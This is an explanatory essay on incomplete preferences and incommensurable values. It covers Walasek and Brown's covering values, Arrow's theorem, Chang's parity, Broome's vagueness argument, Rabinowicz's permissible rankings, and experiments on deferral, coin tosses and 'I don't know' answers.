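Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value. If being outgoing and conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a lot of one can make up for a little less of the other. The two traits may matter in different proportions for research. A person therefore needs a separate set of weights for each covering value, although most models of choice allow only one.

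The covering value that matters can also change with a person's goals and current state. Someone who is thirsty picks a sorbet over a bag of fries, and someone who is hungry picks the fries. Walasek and Brown see nothing irrational in this, because each choice is right by the value that mattered at the time. Choosing is harder when several covering values matter at once. Walasek and Brown think people then either decide by just one of them or count the values on which each option is better.

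Neither method requires knowing how much better an option is. Even if nobody can weigh three units of fuel economy against six units of performance, it is enough to know which car comes first on each. Walasek and Brown therefore favour models that use only ranks, such as "decision by sampling", which Stewart and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, a person judges her salary by thinking of a few others and counting how many are lower. If she thinks of two lower salaries and six higher ones, hers gets a value of 2/8, or 0.25. Extended versions of the model count how often each option beats the alternatives that come to mind.

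### What Arrow's theorem adds

Choosing by ranks has a cost, which Walasek and Brown derive from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings into one. Walasek and Brown put criteria in the place of voters, as others had done before them. The theorem then concerns any method of combining rankings on several criteria into an overall ranking, and four requirements on that method:

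- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, however the criteria rank the options.
- If one option beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way whatever the others favour.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method meets all four. The traveller who goes by the majority of her criteria fails the first requirement, because her preferences form a cycle. Walasek and Brown also give an example of a method that fails the third. A tenant ranks three apartments on seven criteria:

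| Criteria | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent, parking | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size, decoration | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

The tenant gives each apartment 1 point for every criterion on which it ranks first, 2 for every second place and 3 for every third, and picks the lowest total. Apartment 1 wins with 13 points, against 14 for Apartment 2 and 15 for Apartment 3. Then the landlord lets Apartment 2 to someone else. Apartment 3 is better than Apartment 1 on four of the seven criteria, so with only those two left, it wins by 10 points to 11. The tenant has reversed his preference between Apartments 1 and 3 because Apartment 2, which he was not going to take, is no longer available.

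Walasek and Brown conclude that reversals and cycles are inevitable if there is no common currency. That goes further than Arrow's theorem. They concede that some of the theorem's assumptions might not hold for individuals, for instance if people can use more than ranks. But even a person who has only ranks can stay consistent by giving up a different requirement. A traveller who always goes by sights, and looks at food only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ranking. She breaks the fourth requirement, but that matters less here than in politics, because ignoring a criterion is not unfair to it. The cautious traveller, who prefers one city to another only when it wins on every criterion, meets every requirement except completeness. Leaving some pairs of cities unranked is therefore another way to avoid inconsistency.

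### How good is the evidence?

Walasek and Brown report no new data. They admit that it is hard to prove that something does not exist, but argue that several known findings are less puzzling if there is no common currency. The most direct of these findings comes from experiments in which Deparis and colleagues asked people to choose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the centre. Participants who were allowed to answer "cannot compare" as well as "indifferent" chose "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said that they were indifferent. This is evidence that people distinguish between being unable to compare two options and being indifferent between them, though it does not show why they were unable to compare them.

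Vlaev and colleagues found that how much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. Walasek and Brown think this would be surprising if people could convert pain and money into a common currency. But people often pay more for something when they have more to spend, even if its value to them has not changed, so the result is weaker evidence against a common currency than it seems.

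Brain scans, however, show activity in the same regions when people value money, food and attractive faces, and many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain values different things in a common currency. Walasek and Brown respond by citing Piantadosi and Hayden, who showed that similar patterns can come from a simple rule that goes by whichever attribute varies most between the options and uses no overall value. So the scans don't settle whether the brain has a common currency.

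The claim that stating the covering value would remove inconsistencies rests only on a thought experiment. Walasek and Brown expect that if an experimenter told people to care most about battery life when choosing a phone, adding a third phone would no longer change which of the other two they prefer. They may be right, but people who compare options in a common currency could follow the same instruction by giving battery life more weight, so the result would not show which theory is correct.

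Chang's bad painter also helps to show a problem with the theory itself. If the first job candidate instead had an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 1, and the second had an h-index of 61 and a teaching score of 10, a committee that cares about both research and teaching would hire the second without hesitation. If it had no way to weigh research against teaching, this choice should be as hard as the original one. Walasek and Brown discuss a similar objection by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection immediately accepts a treatment that would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. They reply that simple rules can also produce such choices. For example, the committee might treat a one-point difference in h-index as a tie. But it presumably would not ignore a difference of 22 points, and deciding how large a difference in research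 to ignore for the sake of teaching means making a rough trade-off between them. It seems more likely that people can trade one value for another within limits than that they cannot do so at all.

### Does context restore consistent preferences?

Someone who believes in complete preferences might blame the apparent inconsistency on describing the options too briefly. If the traveller picks Cairo over Amsterdam in March and Amsterdam over Cairo in April, she has chosen from two different pairs, because visiting a city in March is a different option from visiting it in April. One ranking fits both choices, for example Cairo in March first, then Amsterdam in March, Amsterdam in April and Cairo in April. This ranking makes sense if Cairo gets too hot for her in April.

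In the notebook entry *Ubiquitous Incommensurability*, the programmer DRMacIver compares two of his favourite books, a study of classification systems and a romantic comedy set in space. If he could only ever reread one, he would keep the study, because he often uses its ideas. On a desert island he would rather have the comedy, because it is more comforting. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask which he likes better. But he has a clear preference in each situation, and having a book on a desert island is a different option from having it at home. Once the descriptions of the options include the situation, his examples show no gap in his preferences. MacIver expects someone to ask him to assign probabilities to the situations and work out which book he prefers overall, and he refuses. He doesn't need to do this, because he already knows which book he would choose in each situation.

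The traveller with the voucher, by contrast, lacks a preference even between specific options. Suppose she compares a particular week in Cairo with the same week in Beijing, with the date, the weather, the hotels and her state of health all specified. She neither prefers one trip nor finds them equally good, and she still has no preference when the agent adds €20 to the Cairo trip.

The change of context does not explain her choices as preferences either. On Monday she picked Cairo over Beijing, and on Thursday she picked Beijing, even though Cairo now came with the voucher. Treating Cairo on Monday and Cairo on Thursday as different options would make her choices consistent, but the weeks on offer were the same, and she does not care on which day she books. An observer should distinguish two options only if she cares about the difference between them. If he could distinguish them whenever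 that made her choices consistent, no choices could count as inconsistent, and the claim that her preferences are consistent would be empty.

He might answer that something she cares about did change, because she was thinking about sights on Monday and food on Thursday. That could well be why she chose differently, but thinking about food didn't make Beijing the better holiday. She will be in Cairo or Beijing weeks later, when sights and food will both matter to her, whereas a thirsty person who chooses a sorbet will have it while she is still thirsty.

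Chang describes people who do this on purpose. Someone who cannot tell whether she would enjoy a Hitchcock film more than Bach played on wine glasses may choose by novelty instead. She can now choose easily, but she has answered a different question. If the traveller picks Beijing because she wants to go somewhere new, she has a reason for her choice but may still have no view about which city would make the better holiday.

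The saying is more accurate about close cases. The more two options differ in kind, the more roughly a person is likely to weigh their advantages against each other, and the more one option must improve before she prefers it. But the traveller might weigh the cities' advantages roughly because she has not thought enough about what she wants, or because "better holiday" has no precise meaning, and she cannot tell which from the difference between the cities.

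## A legal career or a musical one: ignorance, vagueness or parity

Philosophers have mostly discussed close cases like this using careers. In Joseph Raz's 1986 version, a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that slightly improving the legal career does not seem to change this. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) replaces the clarinettist with a philosopher and improves the legal career by adding $1,000 to the salary. The raise plays the same role as the traveller's voucher. Below, a graduate chooses between law and music, and "law+" is the legal career with the raise.

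### What is better and what she prefers

Raz and Chang ask which career is better for the graduate, whereas de Sousa's earlier example concerned what a woman prefers. These questions can have different answers. The graduate might know too little about law to have a preference, even if law is better for her. If neither career is better, she might still prefer music, either by mistake or, on one account discussed below, without any mistake. So showing that neither career is better does not show that she lacks a preference, or vice versa.

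A model with invented numbers makes the explanations easier to compare. Suppose only fulfilment and security matter. Law scores 4 for fulfilment and 8 for security, music scores 8 and 4, and each $1,000 of extra salary adds 0.1 to law's security score. The overall score is a weighted average of the two, and any weight on fulfilment from 40% to 60% seems reasonable.

| Weight on fulfilment | Law | Law+ | Music |
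|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.40 | 6.46 | 5.60 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.00 |
| 60% | 5.60 | 5.64 | 6.40 |

The raise makes law better at every weight, but it moves law ahead of music only at weights from 50% to about 50.6%, where the two were tied or almost tied. Law would need a raise of more than $20,000 to be better than music at every reasonable weight.

The explanations differ over what these weights are. One of them may be correct without the graduate knowing which. The phrase "better career" may leave open which weight to use, or she may be free to adopt any of them. Or perhaps no weight is correct, because the merits of law and music do not trade off in this way.

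### Not knowing which career is better

Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that neither career is better and that the raise doesn't change this. According to Raleigh, Regan thought she should conclude only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. Ignorance easily explains why she still doesn't know which is better after the raise. If every weight from 40% to 60% seems equally likely to be correct, the chance that law is better is 50%, and the raise increases it only to about 53%.

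It is harder to explain why she has no preference. Suppose she can choose between winning $100 if a coin lands heads and winning $101 if it lands tails. She has no idea which bet will win, but she prefers the second. Similarly, law+ averages 6.05 over all the weights and music averages 6, so a graduate who is merely unsure of the correct weight has a reason to prefer law+. To explain the missing preference, a defender of this view must add that she cannot say how likely each weight is to be correct, or that she prefers one career without knowing it.

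Chang objects that in some hard cases there is nothing left to be ignorant of. Someone tastes a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so a sceptic would have to claim that she could never know this about herself. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that memory might be at fault, since the taste of the coffee fades before she gets to the tea. Chang answers by replacing the drinks with two dresses that a person can see side by side.

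A sceptic can accept this about drinks and dresses and still insist that one career is better, because nobody can judge with the same authority how her life as a lawyer would go. For such cases Chang describes an appointments committee that compares two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their writings. Its members study the work, consult widely and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this, rather than having merely failed to find a winner. Anyone who calls them mistaken must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. The example is less convincing than the coffee one, because the committee would probably have had the same experience if one philosopher were slightly more talented in a way nobody could detect.

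Chang also has an argument that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. If a single dollar cannot take it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it must be neither worse nor better. It cannot be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

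Someone who thinks the two careers are hard to compare because of ignorance will accept that a single dollar can sometimes decide which is better. If the correct weight in the model is 45%, law is better than music after a pay cut of $7,272 and worse after a pay cut of $7,273, though nobody would notice the change.

If ignorance fully explains the graduate's indecision, she should feel unsure and want more information. A summer with a law firm and another with an orchestra should help her decide, and whatever she concludes should seem to her to have been true all along. The explanation is much less convincing if she already knows both lives well and still cannot decide. Its defenders can say that no one can know the answer, but then they no longer predict that information will help.

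### Indifference without transitivity

One can also avoid a gap by keeping completeness and giving up transitivity, as in Raleigh's reversal of the small improvement argument. The graduate is then indifferent between law and music, and between law+ and music, although she prefers law+ to law. De Sousa noticed that one could describe his own example this way, but he preferred to call the alternatives incomparable.

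Preferences like these could come from differences too small to notice. Chang mentions that an extra grain of sugar can make a drink sweeter even though nobody can taste the difference. In a long row of cups, each with one more grain than the one before, a drinker might find any two neighbouring cups equally good and still prefer the last cup to the first.

The graduate, however, notices the $1,000 and wants it. One could reply that the raise matters when she compares two legal careers but is too small to matter in the much rougher comparison with music. That may be true, but then she is not indifferent in the strict sense, and she still has a gap in her preferences.

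Giving up transitivity is even less attractive for claims about what is better. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, observes that many people would call the transitivity of "equally good" a conceptual truth, whereas the transitivity of indifference may be only a very reasonable requirement. On this view, a person's indifference could fail to be transitive even though "equally good" always is.

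If the graduate is indifferent, she should also be happy to toss a coin, and further thought need not change this. Someone who lies awake over her choice of career is probably not indifferent.

### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. John Broome proposed in 1997 that "better" has borderline cases too. On his view, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music, and the same goes for the claim that music is better than law.

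Such cases arise only when the options are fairly evenly matched. Carlson (2003), in *John Broomes argument mot ojämförbara värden*, adapts Broome's example of a stuntman and a philosopher. A very successful career as a stuntman might be clearly better than a very poor one as a philosopher, and a very successful career as a philosopher might be clearly better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Broome illustrates this by holding one option fixed and arranging versions of the other in a line. In the model, legal careers that pay over $20,000 more than the original are better than music at every reasonable weight, and those that pay over about $13,300 less are worse at every reasonable weight. Legal careers in between are better at some weights and worse at others. If each weight is an acceptable way of making "better career" precise, the careers in between are the borderline cases.

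This also explains why it seems that a single dollar could never take a career from worse to better. At each weight some dollar does, but which dollar it is depends on the weight, so no particular dollar definitely does.

Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for careers that are truly neither better, worse nor equally good. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to the graduate, it holds that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. The argument runs roughly as follows:

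1. Suppose that for some legal careers in the middle of the line, it is simply false that they are better than music and false that they are worse.
2. This zone has a vague upper edge. No exact salary is the first at which law becomes better, so at some salaries it is neither true nor false that law is better.
3. At those salaries it is false that music is better, because it was already false at the lower salaries in the zone.
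4. By the collapsing principle, law is therefore better at those salaries, which contradicts step 2.

Broome concludes there is no such zone. He thinks neither claim is false in the middle of the line, so the principle does not apply there and his own view avoids the contradiction.

Broome supports the principle by comparing it to weighing two objects, since scales tip towards the heavier one however small the difference. If it is false that music is better and not false that law is, then law has an advantage, and he thinks any advantage is enough to make it better. Chang replies that this is plausible only for qualities that, like weight, have a unit of measurement. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction as soon as anything is a borderline case, so it is false if there are borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if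 there are none. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) also casts doubt on the principle. The comparison with scales is weak in any case, because the heavier object has extra weight, but the legal career gains no extra merit from one claim being false and the other borderline.

Vagueness could still explain the graduate's case without this principle. Elson defends the vagueness view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that it accounts for most of the puzzling features of such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters also argue that the view is simpler because everyone already accepts vagueness, whereas the alternative adds a new relation between options.

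Chang denies that hard cases are borderline cases. One reason to agree with her is that people can often settle a borderline case by decree. A barber who gives bald men a discount can decide where baldness begins, which leaves nothing to argue about. But if the graduate decreed that fulfilment counts for 45% of what makes a career better, she still wouldn't know which career to choose. A supporter of the vagueness view can reply that her decree seems unsatisfactory because more is at stake. If bald men received a large pension, a decree about borderline baldness would seem just as unsatisfactory.

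On this view, the graduate could know everything about both careers and still find no answer. With more thought she might give "better career" a more precise meaning, and someone else might give it a different precise meaning without either being wrong.

Whether she has a gap in her preferences depends on what is vague. As Elson describes the view, it is definitely true that either one career is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. If her preferences are vague in the same way, it is definitely true that she either prefers one career or is indifferent, so her preferences are complete. But if only the phrase "better career" is vague, and she makes no judgement for that reason, she has a real gap.

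### Strictly incomparable or on a par

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Chang agrees that neither is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they may still be comparable. The narrower term "strictly incomparable" applies to two options only if no positive comparison of any kind holds between them, so options that are on a par are not strictly incomparable.

Chang argues that this need not be a dispute about words, using the example of someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person tastes two identical bowls of ice cream, finds neither tastier and declares them incomparable, overlooking the possibility that they are equally good. Chang thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may similarly have overlooked a fourth way in which things can compare, which is parity.

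Her main argument for this is the chaining argument, which appeared earlier with Mozart and a series of artists leading up to Michelangelo. It can be adapted to the careers:

1. A dull and badly paid legal career in which the graduate loses every case is worse than the musical career, so the two are comparable.
2. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from this dismal career to the legal career she could actually have.
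3. A small improvement in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair strictly incomparable.
4. So the legal career she could actually have is comparable with the musical one.
5. Neither of these careers is better, and they are not equally good, so they compare in a fourth way, which is parity.

Chang restricts step 3 in two ways. First, it does not apply when a fixed rule decides what is comparable. Suppose one state of society counts as better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another, the states are strictly incomparable. But if the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better, so a small change has made the pair comparable.

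Second, each improvement must leave the same kinds of merit relevant to the comparison. Chang imagines a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which she gives as the average income of the richest 1% of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class. If that matters to the comparison, it is a merit that the earlier careers lacked, so step 3 does not cover the change.

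Elson objects that "comparable" may be vague. If so, the worst legal careers in the series would definitely be comparable with music and the best definitely would not, with no sharp line between them. Each step would seem harmless, as in the paradox of the heap, but it would not follow that the last career is comparable with music. Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that two things are either comparable or not, without degrees, though she was not certain that this settled it.

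Elson adds that the argument fails even if "comparable" is precise. Someone who believes in strict incomparability would then expect a sharp line somewhere in the series, and so would have no reason to accept step 3. This seems right. Parity may still exist, but the chaining argument cannot establish that it does. *Parity Defined in Terms of* also criticizes Chang's positive description of parity as sketchy.

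Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, defends incomparability against parity. He thinks two options are incomparable when their merits have no common unit, neither kind of merit is definitely more important, and neither option's advantage is trivial. The last condition explains why people can easily rank a good career above a dismal one. Boot's main example is a health budget that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Of the 1,000, half have a serious form of a disease and would each gain the equivalent of one year in full health. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Boot argues that in such cases nobody can give a complete and impartial justification for treating one group instead of the other.

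Critics see this as a reason to doubt that strict incomparability is common. Chang thinks that a choice is justified only if the options are comparable, so the graduate could not justify choosing either career if the two were strictly incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker standard, which it traces to the economist Amartya Sen: she need only choose a career that is not worse than the other. That seems enough for someone who has to choose, and it allows her to choose either.

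On both views, more information need not help, and the graduate may well feel torn. The views differ more about what happens after she chooses. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for it. If the graduate commits herself to music, a later raise of $1,000 for lawyers should not lead her to switch to law. Chang's account does not explain why she should stay in music if the careers are strictly incomparable.

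Regret would not show that the careers are incomparable, because people can also regret what they give up when they know which option is better. The encyclopedia takes this point from the philosopher James Griffin and illustrates it with someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. She chooses two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate but may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate.

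### Which preferences are permissible?

Rabinowicz separates parity from strict incomparability by asking which preferences a rational person could have. Since he uses preferences to define "better", he cannot also define a preference as a judgement that something is better. He treats it instead as a disposition to make a deliberate choice for reasons. He then considers every ranking of the options that it would be rationally permissible to have, including rankings with gaps:

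- Law is better than music if every permissible ranking puts law above music.
- They are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them.
- They are on a par if some permissible rankings put law above music and others put music above law.
- They are strictly incomparable if every permissible ranking has a gap between them.

Suppose that music can come with a $1,000 raise too ("music+"), and that only two rankings are permissible:

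| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Law+ | Music+ |
| Second | Law | Music |
| Third | Music+ | Law+ |
| Worst | Music | Law |

Law+ is better than law, and music+ is better than music, because both rankings put them in that order. But the two rankings order every pair of a legal career and a musical one differently, so all those pairs are on a par, which is why neither raise settles the choice.

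Rabinowicz developed this account from a proposal by the philosopher Joshua Gert, who gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. For Gert, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Rabinowicz shows that such ranges cannot represent some ordinary cases, using trips to Australia and South Africa with an optional bonus of $100. The same problem arises for the careers. The range for law+ must lie wholly above law's. If the top of law's range is at least as high as the top of music's, the range for law+ also lies wholly above music's, and law+ is better than music. If music's range reaches higher, music+ is better than law by the same reasoning. So at least one of the raises would have to settle the choice. Chang also argues that ranges cannot represent parity, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*.

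On Rabinowicz's account, the two careers are strictly incomparable only if it would be irrational for the graduate to prefer either one or to be indifferent. It is not enough that she could rationally lack a preference. His most promising example is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her two children to save. It may be as wrong for her to prefer one child's survival as to be indifferent. But it would be odd to call the graduate irrational for preferring music, so on this account the careers are more likely to be on a par.

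Rabinowicz admits a weakness in his account, which is that if "better" depends on permissible preferences, its transitivity depends on a requirement that preferences be transitive, and that requirement is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Johan Gustafsson's objection that the argument for a fourth relation of value works equally well for preferences. If the graduate neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them, she may have a fourth attitude towards them. One could reply that Rabinowicz already allows for missing preferences, so he can describe her without a fourth attitude. A defender of the objection would have to show that her attitude is more than a missing preference.

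The account also allows for some vagueness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to the model and doubts Broome's claim that it rules out incomparability. For example, rankings that give fulfilment a weight of 45% or 55% could be clearly permissible, while it is vague whether a ranking with a weight of 61% is. The two careers would then definitely be on a par.

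Rabinowicz thinks lacking a preference typically feels different from being indifferent. An indifferent person looks at the options and picks one. Someone who lacks a preference sees reasons on both sides, cannot or will not balance them, and eventually chooses without resolving the conflict.

If law and music are on a par, the graduate may, but need not, have a gap in her preferences. After more thought she might come to prefer music, while an equally rational and well-informed friend with the same opportunities comes to prefer law. Neither has made a mistake or discovered which career is better. So although people often make up their minds eventually, this does not show that they had a hidden preference from the start. A sceptic about gaps would need evidence that they could have made up their minds in only one way.

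## Rome, Paris and laboratory lotteries: evidence from people's choices

The traveller and the graduate have gaps in their preferences by stipulation. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people have them, but the usual kind cannot settle the question, because the experimenter only records which of two options a person takes. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, observes that choices directly reveal preferences only if one assumes that preferences are complete.

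Economists and psychologists have therefore let people do something other than choose: postpone the choice for a fee, leave it to a coin toss, or say that they do not know which option they prefer. None of these responses proves that a person has a gap in her preferences. She might postpone a choice because she hopes to learn more, or toss a coin because the options are exactly tied.

### Paying to postpone a choice

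The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat the story because a complete ranking cannot explain it. Someone who ranked all the options, and ranked each encyclopedia above buying nothing, would have bought the better one, or either one if they were tied.

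Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found the same pattern in several studies. People became more likely to put off a decision, look for further options or accept a default when the experimenters enlarged or improved the set of options. They put off the decision more often when offered two options with different advantages than when offered only one. Someone who always picks the most valuable option would not do this, since adding an option never lowers the highest value available.

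Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, made people pay a little for postponing and built the small improvement argument into the price. Translated to the traveller, their design gives her three offers:

- commit today to Cairo, with a €20 voucher
- commit today to Beijing, with a €20 voucher
- choose between Cairo and Beijing next week, without a voucher

If she prefers Cairo, she should commit to Cairo and take the voucher. If she is indifferent, she should commit to either city, because either one with the voucher is better than either without it. Only choosing the third offer suggests a gap in her preferences. In the experiment, the options were a lottery and a sum of money, and committing slightly raised the prizes. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were "significantly incomplete".

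The design rules out indifference well, but it does not rule out ignorance. A traveller who expects to know her own mind better next week has a good reason to give up €20, even if she has a complete ranking that she hasn't yet discovered. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between gaps in preferences and a wish to stay flexible.

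Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headphones instead of lotteries. They picked five headsets with similar prices but different merits (the only wireless one, for instance, came from a less familiar brand) and showed students at St Andrews all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group of 128 had to choose from every menu, while the other group of 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each student, let her make a final choice from it, and gave one student in four the headset she had chosen. Winners who had earlier postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who had chosen a headset and then switched to another lost £4 or £6.

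Of the students who were free to postpone, 35% did so at least once, and they postponed at nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment they could try out the headsets before the final choice, and in the second they learned nothing new before it. They postponed about equally often in both, so they probably weren't postponing mainly to learn more about the headsets.

The students who could postpone also chose more consistently. A single ranking of the headsets explained every choice for 71% of them, compared with 57% of those who had to choose each time. But people who choose less often have fewer chances to be inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. This removed most of the difference, leaving 61% for the students who could postpone and 57% for those who couldn't.

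The better evidence for gaps comes from a personality questionnaire, with items such as "I find it easy to make decisions". The table gives the percentage of students with fully consistent choices among the least and the most indecisive third:

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive students | 70% | 72% |
| Indecisive students | 47% | 78% |

If gaps in people's rankings cause inconsistent choices, being able to postpone should make people with gaps more consistent and make little difference to the others. This is what happened. One student's answers exactly matched a ranking with gaps. She chose each of two headsets over the same two rivals, but postponed when asked to choose between her two favourites.

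Other deferrals are harder to explain by gaps. In the first experiment, 58 students paid to postpone when the menu had only one headset, so they had nothing to compare it with. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, leaving 86 students in that group. Perhaps the 58 misunderstood the task, or wanted to try on the headset first. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, whether or not the options were in conflict, and even when waiting cost money and brought no benefit. The exception was a choice in which one option was clearly best. The traveller might pay to postpone simply because a holiday matters to her.

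### Leaving it to a coin

A person who tosses a coin between two options might be indifferent, so Cettolin and Riedl offered a coin toss repeatedly while varying one option. Their participants made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls coloured red or black, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. For someone who chose red, the first urn held 100 red balls in the first decision, 95 in the second, and so on down to none. The second urn held an unknown mixture that stayed the same throughout. In every decision, participants could instead tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" and let a fair random device choose for them.

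A strictly indifferent person can choose this answer at most once, because any change in the number of winning balls would make them prefer one of the options. About half of the participants chose it more than once. Hardly anyone did so in a control experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness and a loose idea of indifference are poor explanations.

But some people may like the coin toss itself. If the traveller doesn't know how an urn is filled, tossing a coin between it and a known urn makes her less dependent on the unknown mixture, as when an investor spreads her money. She might then tick the middle answer repeatedly and still have complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this in a further experiment in which, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, participants could pay a small amount for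 the toss. Someone who wants the protection should be willing to pay, while someone who merely cannot rank the urns has no reason to. About half of the participants had repeatedly left the choice to chance. Of these, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly one participant in four gave fairly clear evidence of a gap. Even this may be too many, since a person can like a coin toss without liking it enough to pay.

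Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, separated the two explanations without charging for the toss. They showed 218 undergraduates in Toronto pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet on which was larger. For each shape, a student also stated the lowest chance of winning at which she would take a lottery for the same prize instead of betting on that shape. She could give one figure or a range within which a coin would decide between the bet and the lottery. Finally, she could bet on the left shape or the right one, or divide her chances between them.

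Suppose a student gives the range 45% to 55% for both shapes. Halevy and colleagues show that no complete preferences of a very general kind, including those of people who like to hedge, allow this. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. At 55%, she chose a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery, although she could have had the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she finds the toss at least as good as the lottery.
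2. The same is true of a toss between the right bet and the lottery.
3. Someone who likes to hedge finds an even mixture of these two tosses at least as good as the lottery too.
4. This mixture gives her a bet half of the time and the lottery the other half. Because the bet is equally often on the left and on the right shape, it wins half of the time whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance is therefore 25% + 27.5% = 52.5%.
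5. So she finds a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize, which is absurd.

Step 1 fails if her preferences have a gap. She may have taken the toss because she could not rank the bet and the lottery, so her choice does not show that she found the toss at least as good.

The students divided their chances between the two shapes in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these rounds to indifference, 38% to hedging and 30% (about 19% of all rounds) to gaps in preferences. They call the share due to gaps a lower bound, because people with gaps can also answer in ways that complete preferences allow. But a few of the rounds attributed to gaps may be mistakes, since the students had given exact figures rather than ranges.

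One comparison in the experiment resembles the traveller's problem. Each student saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Students could compare the squares by the length of one side, but they had to combine height and width to compare the rectangles. They were about as likely to bet correctly on either pair. Yet they gave at least one range in 54% of the rounds with rectangles and 32% of those with squares, and their answers ruled out complete preferences in 28% of rectangle rounds and 19% of square rounds. Having to combine two dimensions seems to produce gaps in preferences even when the comparison is no harder to get right.

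These gaps, however, are between bets. Everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, and measuring the shapes would have removed the difficulty. Ignorance therefore caused the gap here, rather than being an alternative explanation for people's choices. It could do the same for the graduate if she cannot say how likely law is to be the better career. The experiment does not show whether a traveller who knows all about Cairo and Beijing can still have no preference between them.

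### Saying that one does not know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 American participants to compare gambles on what a dictionary's "word of the day" would be three days later. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones. They could rank the first higher, rank the second higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. In another part of the session, they answered the same 50 questions with only the first two answers available.

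To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told people that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and then pick a gamble for them in a decision they would not see. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". Halevy and colleagues object that answering honestly was still not guaranteed to be in people's best interest, and that someone who would have liked a coin toss had no way to convey this to the algorithm.

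Thirty-nine percent of the participants said "I don't know" at least once, but those who did gave that answer only about three times in 50. Across all participants, it was the answer in only 2% to 3% of comparisons, so a typical participant had something close to a full ranking of these gambles.

Participants could answer "exactly the same", so they didn't need to use "I don't know" for ties, and they seem to have distinguished between the two answers. When the two gambles were identical, 93% of participants called them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants mostly called gambles the same when the payments were similar, and said "I don't know" when the payments were further apart. This fits the idea that trade-offs between very different options are rougher.

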